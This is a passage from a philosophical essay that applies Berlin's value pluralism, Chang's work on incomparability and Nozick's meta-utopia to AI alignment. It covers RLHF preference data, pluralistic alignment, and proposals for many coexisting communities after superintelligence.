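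But Spizzirri moves too quickly from values to options. Berlin said that values lack a common measure, whereas the test concerns particular options. The LessWrong post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* uses an example from Chang to separate the two. Justice and mercy may be incommensurable, but a state policy of proportional punishment still does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. On the moderate reading of Berlin, sensible people can still judge particular cases. If they could judge every case consistently, a utility function could represent all their verdicts, even though nobody could have derived it from fixed weights. So Berlin's case against the perfect society does not by itself rule out a utility function. To rule one out, we would also have to show that some particular options can't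 be ranked, which is plausible in the woman's case but does not follow from the existence of many values.

*The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the small improvement test cannot distinguish options with no ranking from options whose ranking is vague. Other philosophers think that one option is better but we don't know which. Wang replies that the choice would still be hard even if we could predict exactly how each option would turn out. But even then, we might not know how much each consequence matters.

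*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) offers a more formal objection. In a simplified version, two people will each become an artist or a doctor, and neither life is better. Under one plan, a coin flip decides who becomes the artist and who becomes the doctor. Under a second, the coin flip makes them both artists or both doctors, and each gets a small bonus. Each person has the same chances of the two careers under either plan, plus a bonus under the second, so the second plan seems better for both. But however the coins land, one of the two has a different career under the two plans, and a small bonus isn't enough to make one career better than the other. No outcome of the second plan is therefore better than any outcome of the first. Anyone who believes in incommensurable lives must deny either that the second plan is better or that a better gamble needs at least one better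 outcome. I would deny the latter, but doing so is a real drawback, and drawbacks of this sort are why the question remains open.

### Acting without a ranking

A commenter on McCay's post objected that if values were incommensurable, an agent would always be paralysed, because nearly every action has some chance of trading one value against another. Since agents do act, the commenter argued, they must already be trading values off. The commenter added that we should give some credence to values being commensurable, and that this possibility should decide what we do if incommensurability gives us no reason to act either way.

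But an agent can choose without ranking. Wang gives the example of picking Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The booking looks the same whether the traveller preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and came to prefer Lisbon by thinking further. Chang, in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, distinguishes people who commit to an option, making it more valuable for themselves, from people who drift into one. The commenter's second point is also wrong, because we can still have reasons when options are incommensurable. The woman deciding whether to emigrate has strong reasons on both sides, and she can't work out an exchange rate from a small credence that one exists.

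Choosing without a ranking carries a risk over time. Someone who swaps A+ for B, and later B for A, ends up with something worse than she started with, although neither swap looked bad. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. An AI could follow the same rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not maximise a single utility function.

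This answer to the commenter also weakens Spizzirri's argument. A system can keep several objectives separate and discard an option only when another is better on some objective and worse on none. Spizzirri replies that the system must still choose among the remaining options by a hidden weighting, arbitrarily, or by asking a human each time, and that choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim to be aligned. But if none of the remaining options is better than the others, a person who picks one hasn't acted against her values, and neither has an AI that picks for her.

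It is difficult to identify the cases in which picking is acceptable. Keeping every option that wins on some objective is far too permissive, because it would mean keeping both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models with somewhat different weights and treating a choice as hard when their rankings differ. Suppose, with invented scores out of 20, that one policy gets 8 for liberty and 2 for security, while another gets 2 and 8. A model that gives liberty 60% of the weight scores them 5.6 and 4.4, and a model that gives it 40% scores them 4.4 and 5.6. Raising the first policy's liberty score to 9 improves its total in both models, but their rankings still differ, as the small improvement test requires. At 12, both models rank it first. This method lets the agent recognise a hard choice, but someone must first decide that 40%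 and 60% are reasonable weights and that 10% is not.

Wang's argument applies most directly to systems that optimise over real options, such as the planning software in a self-driving car. A chatbot can describe a choice as hard, but Wang thinks it is unclear whether the chatbot is weighing anything when it does so. Still, developers usually train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this process is flawed because it generally forces people to state a preference and does not let them say the two answers are incomparable. Written principles don't remove the problem either. Spizzirri points out that telling a model to be helpful and harmless does not tell it what to do when helping someone might cause harm.

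### Disagreement and inner conflict

In his 1988 address, published in The New York Review of Books, Berlin said that values can clash between cultures, between groups, and "between you and me", but also within one person. Writing on AI often fails to distinguish conflicts between people from conflicts within a person. *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the version he later included in a book, gives the example of someone for whom justice and mercy are both ultimate values. Even if everyone on Earth shared that person's outlook, the conflict between justice and mercy would remain.

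Most work on pluralistic alignment deals with disagreement between people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that standard training aims at average preferences and so smooths over legitimate differences. One remedy is to match a model's answers to the spread of values in a population, so that if 70% of people favour one answer, the model gives it about 70% of the time. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does this with data on people's actual values, whereas an earlier method used separate models to represent different communities.

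That improves on averaging if the aim is to represent a divided public. But a survey that forces a choice could return 50–50 both in a town where half the people firmly prefer liberty to security in some case and half firmly prefer the reverse, and in a town where everyone is torn and answers more or less at random. Matching the result would describe the first town correctly but wrongly portray the second as split into opposed camps. Wang makes the same point about experts, who could agree completely about which values matter and also that no precise set of weights is correct.

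Surveys could offer "incomparable" as an answer, but Wang doubts that most respondents could tell it apart from "equal" or "not sure". *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Rashid Mushkani, 2026) describes a project that illustrates the difficulty. Participants proposed 634 concepts for judging images of public spaces, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The team then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and turned them into training targets by majority vote. People favoured the trained model's images over the original model's more often than not, but neutral verdicts remained common. Mushkani notes that a neutral verdict might reflect a balanced trade-off, too little visual evidence or disagreement, among other things.

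In a different approach, which researchers call Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable answers. This can help a person torn between options as well as a divided public, because it shows her what she would lose with each choice. It works for advice but not for action, since an AI that allocates a hospital bed can't give it to two patients.

The word "pluralism" adds to the confusion. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which examines the theories of value behind highly cited alignment papers, defines pluralism partly as recognising that values are "culturally relative". Berlin's pluralism was not relativism, so under it an AI would not have to accept slavery even if a society approved of it.

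### Who decides the trade-offs

If Berlin is right, no final ordering of values settles every conflict correctly, so neither people nor a superintelligence could find one. His view still allows fixed prohibitions on the worst acts, which fit his belief in a shared moral core. It also allows using a formula for a particular purpose, as long as people treat its weights as something they decided rather than discovered.

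The allocation of donated livers is a good example. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that used historical US data to simulate hundreds of policies. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Sharing livers more widely gives sicker patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organs. The researchers could eliminate policies that did worse on one count and no better on any other. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers, and it could not have been settled with more computing power.

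Berlin's pluralism does not determine whether doctors, patients, voters or an AI company should make that choice. His liberalism favours letting people choose for themselves, but this requires premises beyond pluralism, and it is of little help when giving a liver to one patient means denying it to another. His advice that "the concrete situation is almost everything", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is also hard to apply to software that handles thousands of cases by one rule. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang's team at Oxford is building tools that detect hard choices and bring in human input. This approach suits a court better than a self-driving car in traffic, where stopping to ask could be dangerous.

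Proposals about who should decide therefore draw on other ideas. Mushkani cites Berlin against a single master scale, but uses work on procedural justice to argue that the people an AI affects should be able to contest its categories and how it combines their judgments, not just supply data. In the public-space project, that would include the right to reopen the six criteria. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each kind of AI system to follow standards negotiated by the people with a stake in it, so that different systems can serve different ends. Berlin's views are compatible with both proposals, but also with a parliament setting the weights by majority vote and revising them after the next election.

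## Nozick and the proposal for many communities after superintelligence

A parliament that sets the same trade-offs for everyone has to overrule people who would have chosen differently. Nozick's meta-utopia avoids some of these conflicts by letting people with different priorities live under different rules. Writers on AI mostly cite Popper and Berlin to warn that nobody may impose an ideal on everyone else. Several of these writers take the same warning from Nozick, but they also use him to describe a good future, in which many kinds of society exist side by side and people choose among them.

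### Danaher's virtual worlds

John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that machines can take over most work and that we should welcome this, because work is bad for most people. He worries more about life outside work. If AI also makes the discoveries and solves the social problems, people may passively receive good things they did little to bring about. People could respond by merging with the machines, but Danaher prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which they retreat to worlds that technology creates and sustains.

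Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter set out Danaher's two main arguments in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* (2023). The first comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who thought that once machines could supply whatever we wanted, everything we still did for ourselves would be a kind of game. Danaher adds that games leave plenty of room for skill and achievement. His second argument is that virtual worlds are a more practical way to realise Nozick's meta-utopia than anything we could build on land.

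Two of the practical obstacles are communities that want to expand and the division of land. In his blog post *What is Utopia?* (2016), Danaher explains that Nozick distinguished communities that tolerate others, "missionary" ones that try to persuade them, and "imperialist" ones that would use force. Imperialist communities threaten the others, and any division of land gives some groups natural advantages. According to Synapse Analytics' *Automation of Labor*, a company blog post on the book, Danaher thinks that virtual worlds could solve both problems, because an empire could keep expanding in its own world without affecting anyone outside it. Moving should also be cheap, which would answer Bader's point that people may stay in a place they dislike because they can't afford to leave.

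A virtual empire may not satisfy an imperialist, because a conqueror usually wants to rule real people. If his subjects are characters without minds, he must be fooled or settle for a pretence. If they have minds, they are his victims and need a way out. The problem of territory also remains, since virtual worlds run on computers and electricity that somebody owns. Cea and colleagues object to the environmental harm and to making human relationships depend on technology. They also point out that Danaher defines "virtual" so broadly that it includes games in the physical world, which would not help with the land problem.

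Nozick himself would probably have chosen not to live in Danaher's worlds. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also contains his "experience machine", which gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. He thought we should refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. Danaher's worlds would contain other real people, so friendships there could be genuine, and Danaher has since defended the possibility of a meaningful life in them. But Nozick later imagined a machine that everybody shared and still found it objectionable. His objections are a reason for him not to enter, but under his framework, others would have to be free to do so.

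### MacAskill's use of free choice

In a note to the viatopia essay in Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill says one could interpret Nozick's meta-utopia as a proposal for viatopia. He groups it with "Archipelago", a similar idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, and with the "morally exploratory world" from his book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill's version relies on people choosing freely where to live, which he expects will make the best societies prevail eventually.

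This gives Nozick's framework a different purpose. Nozick also expected people to leave communities that failed them, but he expected many different ones to survive, because people differ. He protects choice even when people choose badly, whereas MacAskill wants their choices to reveal which societies are best, and migration is weak evidence of that. Suppose one community offers comfort and another a harder life looking after wild animals, and nearly everyone moves to the first. Nozick would not object as long as the second could continue, but MacAskill would learn only that people like comfort, not that the comfortable society is morally better. To learn more from people's choices, he needs them to reflect on their values before they move, which may be why he lists reflection among the conditions for viatopia.

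Viatopia is also an intermediate stage, whereas Nozick's framework could be permanent. One commenter on the essay suggested aiming for viatopia "all the way down", a society that never settles on a final answer about how to live. That would bring MacAskill's proposal closer to Nozick's.

### Ramsahoye's four outcomes

The most detailed attempt to work out how such a world might function is by Max Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* He builds on the economist Robin Hanson's remark that a utopia has a garden, a wall and a world, meaning its internal relations, its dealings with outsiders and its part in wider government. Ramsahoye turns these into two variables. "Cultural integrity" is how well a community keeps its identity as members arrive and children grow up. "Membrane permeability" is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Together they give four outcomes:

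| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures keep their identity** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: many sealed societies that nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct societies with free movement between them |
| **Cultures lose their identity** | Cultural collapse: stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

He thinks today's world has features of both a meta-utopia and a meta-dystopia. States mostly leave each other's internal affairs alone, at least in principle, but immigration laws restrict movement and existing states own nearly all the land, so people can't easily start a new society.

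Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of the article, sees the central difficulty as a conflict between protecting a community and leaving its members free. A community that fears takeover can close its borders and filter what its members read, but this also traps them and cuts them off from better ideas. Opening the borders frees them but exposes the community to takeover. Aggarwal thinks a solution depends on selective defence, such as blocking manipulative propaganda while letting ordinary foreign news through, and says that nobody yet knows whether this is possible. If it isn't, the two variables are not independent, because communities would have to close their borders to keep their identity, and the top right corner of the table might be out of reach.

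Ramsahoye proposes several remedies. A democratic world federation would guarantee people's freedom to enter and leave communities, and would let dissatisfied groups found new ones. Technology for resisting manipulation would have to be more effective than technology for spreading it. A parliament of AI representatives, each speaking for one culture, would settle disputes. Ramsahoye prefers voluntary cooperation, but would allow non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. He says that if defence fails, the federation may have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them.

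He doesn't want diversity for its own sake. He thinks it would be a lesser catastrophe if good societies coexisted forever without any moral progress, and he hopes that humanity may eventually converge on one morality while still living in varied ways. This view is closer to MacAskill's than to Nozick's.

Ramsahoye also claims that meta-utopia has "arguably become the closest to a consensus view" among people in AI alignment, effective altruism and neighbouring circles. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more mixed picture. It sorts the proposals into five overlapping groups:

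- abundance and better bargaining tools make cooperation pay
- diverse communities coexist, with a right to leave
- humanity keeps its options open while it reflects, as in viatopia
- humans accept a limited share of the universe in a deal with AI successors
- AI works out what people would want on reflection

The right to leave is central only to the second group, which the survey calls liberal pluralism. The survey's author likes this group best and thinks that most of the five can be combined. But a single AI that worked out everybody's values and acted on them would claim an authority that liberal pluralists say nobody has. The survey classifies ideas and doesn't count supporters, so it cannot refute Ramsahoye. It suggests that any consensus is about not imposing one vision too soon, which is much less than agreement on Nozick's framework. The author also acknowledges that nearly all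 the proposals come from the same few intellectual circles.

### Krier's bargaining agents

Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), reaches a similar view without naming Nozick, Popper or Berlin. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people whose activities conflict could make deals that benefit everyone involved if bargaining were easy enough. Krier thinks personal AI agents could make it very easy. A delivery truck's agent, for example, might pay a "clean air fee" to residents who dislike diesel fumes, or send the truck another way.

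The state then becomes a "framework guarantor". It enforces contracts, property rights, criminal law and constitutional rights, and leaves most other coordination to the agents. Within the law, companies offer agents with different rules, and a customer who dislikes one company's rules can switch to another. This resembles Nozick's framework, except that people leave a provider rather than a community. The arrangement could also reduce the need to move, because neighbours who value quiet differently can make a deal.

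Bargaining cannot settle who has which rights at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detour costs the delivery firm $3 and that the households on a street would together accept $2 to put up with the truck. If the households have a right to clean air, the firm pays them between $2 and $3 and drives through. If the firm has a right to use the street, it drives through and pays nothing. The truck takes the same route in both cases, but the households are poorer in the second. Krier also notes that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute cheaply because he needs the cash. Krier leaves the initial rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also excludes some dangers from bargaining, since nobody can agree on a price with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen.

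### Whether people could leave

All these proposals depend on people being able to leave. The survey's author warns that a group with far more capable AI could stop them from leaving, and that after a long interstellar journey a traveller might find that her destination had changed beyond recognition.

Children are a problem for a framework of communities even without AI. Nozick said they must somehow learn about the alternatives, and admitted that a strict community might not want them to know about a permissive one nearby. Governments already argue about religious education for the same reason. If the framework never intervenes, children are left to their parents' community, but frequent intervention would decide much of how each community may live.

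Digital minds make this worse, because somebody could design them never to want to leave, however badly their lives went. Nozick ruled out inhabitants who wanted above all to live in their creator's world in his thought experiment, but a real designer could make them. In a 2016 post, Danaher considers requiring people's preferences to be authentic. His example is a woman who wants to dance only because her mother, a failed dancer, berated her into wanting it. He doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between manipulated and natural preferences, since all preferences have causes.

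The framework could prohibit the worst cases without drawing that line. A child from a strict home can grow up to hate it, but a mind built to stay under any treatment cannot. The framework could therefore forbid anyone to create a mind that would want to stay however it was treated. This rule would not protect a mind that was made to enjoy a mediocre life and would leave only if things got worse. Somebody would also have to inspect the minds each community makes, which, as the survey's author notes, would greatly extend the framework's power.

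### Who enforces the framework

People in a meta-utopia may leave any community, but not the central authority that guarantees their right to leave. Nozick accepted that the framework would need such an authority, but said he had nothing special to add to the usual literature on how to control one. That gap matters more after superintelligence, because an authority strong enough to overrule a community with very advanced AI could probably overrule everybody else too. Ramsahoye's federation would have to decide which cultures are dangerously expansionist and which are illegitimately closed, and if it wanted more power, it could place many cultures in either category.

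Krier discusses the related problem that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. He suggests making public dealings transparent and using AI to audit officials. This would make abuses easier to notice, but people would still need a way to stop them.

The survey's author would rather make the world safer for distributed power by developing technology that favours defence over attack, so that communities can protect themselves. The author concedes that centralisation may be inevitable if attack turns out to be easier. Strong defences also create a difficulty for the right to leave, which protects individuals from their own community, because defences that keep out invaders also keep out anyone who comes to help those individuals.

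Nozick's minimal state largely disappears from these proposals. Danaher says in the 2016 post that the utopian argument is interesting whatever one thinks of that state. A society without work has to support people somehow, and Cea and colleagues assume that it could, perhaps through a universal basic income, which would normally require taxes that a minimal state would not levy. Krier wants a leaner state than today's, but would have governments or charities provide agents for the poor. Ramsahoye wants a world government of sorts, and MacAskill's note does not mention the minimal state. A follower of Nozick could accept rules against trapping people or making captive minds, because those rules protect rights, but would find basic incomes and publicly funded agents harder to accept. The proposals keep the variety of communities, the freedom to choose among them and the ban on imposing one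 ideal, which is roughly the part of Nozick's case that survived Bader's criticism.

### When one culture wins

Even if everyone had a perfect right to leave their community, one culture might replace the others. Ramsahoye describes three ways this could happen. An idea might spread because it is contagious, and AI might make it more so. A country that won the AI race might impose its values, at first by force and later through schooling. Or everyone might adopt the same vision of a good society and lose whatever was valuable in the alternatives.

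According to the survey, liberal pluralists would not object if people converged through free choice, but would object if competition or manipulation left them no real alternative. MacAskill hopes for something like convergence through free choice. The two cases may be hard to tell apart. Suppose two communities start with equal populations, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 1%. After 200 years the first has about 98% of the people, although nobody has moved, changed their mind or used force. Digital minds that can copy themselves could produce the same result much sooner.

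One response would be to give small communities resources that they could never lose. The survey describes a "stratified utopia", in which people who care about family and familiar places get Earth and its surroundings, while those who want to do good on the largest possible scale get the distant galaxies. Each side might get about 99% of what it wants. This would keep small cultures alive, but it works only if groups want different things, so it would not resolve a dispute between two groups that claim the same holy site.

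### A free world that misses most of the value

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most of these problems have gone away. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond, choose from many groups and cultures, and do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future could still achieve less than half the value of the best feasible one. By their definition, that means a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than the certainty of this utopia, though they add that it might still be wrong to take the gamble.

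They give many examples of how a society could go wrong without its inhabitants noticing. People might own digital beings and give them much worse lives than they could have had. If digital beings got the vote instead, they might soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. A society might also be content to stay small when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives.

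The authors' simplest model multiplies several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A world that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.74 but a product of about 0.07. If five factors vary independently and every score is equally likely, the expected product is about 0.03. These low values depend heavily on multiplying the factors, and the first world would count as quite good if they were added instead. The more technical part of the argument also assumes that any two futures can be ranked, which the authors call a very substantive assumption. If some of Nozick's communities are incommensurable in the way Berlin's followers suppose, it may make no sense to ask what fraction of the best possible value a mixture of them achieves.

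Nozick could reply that if everyone lives as they choose, nobody is owed an explanation for why the world isn't better. This is a strong answer to the complaint that humanity would stay small, because the people who might have filled the galaxy don't exist. It is weaker for digital beings, because they would exist and might not have chosen their lives.

In the sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a free society might reach a very good future if enough of its members deliberately tried to, and if they could trade with those who wanted other things. They point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. So they are not arguing against freedom. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the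 best possible value need not be barren. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to meta-utopia as a final goal than to MacAskill's use of it as a viatopia, where people still have time to work out what they are missing.
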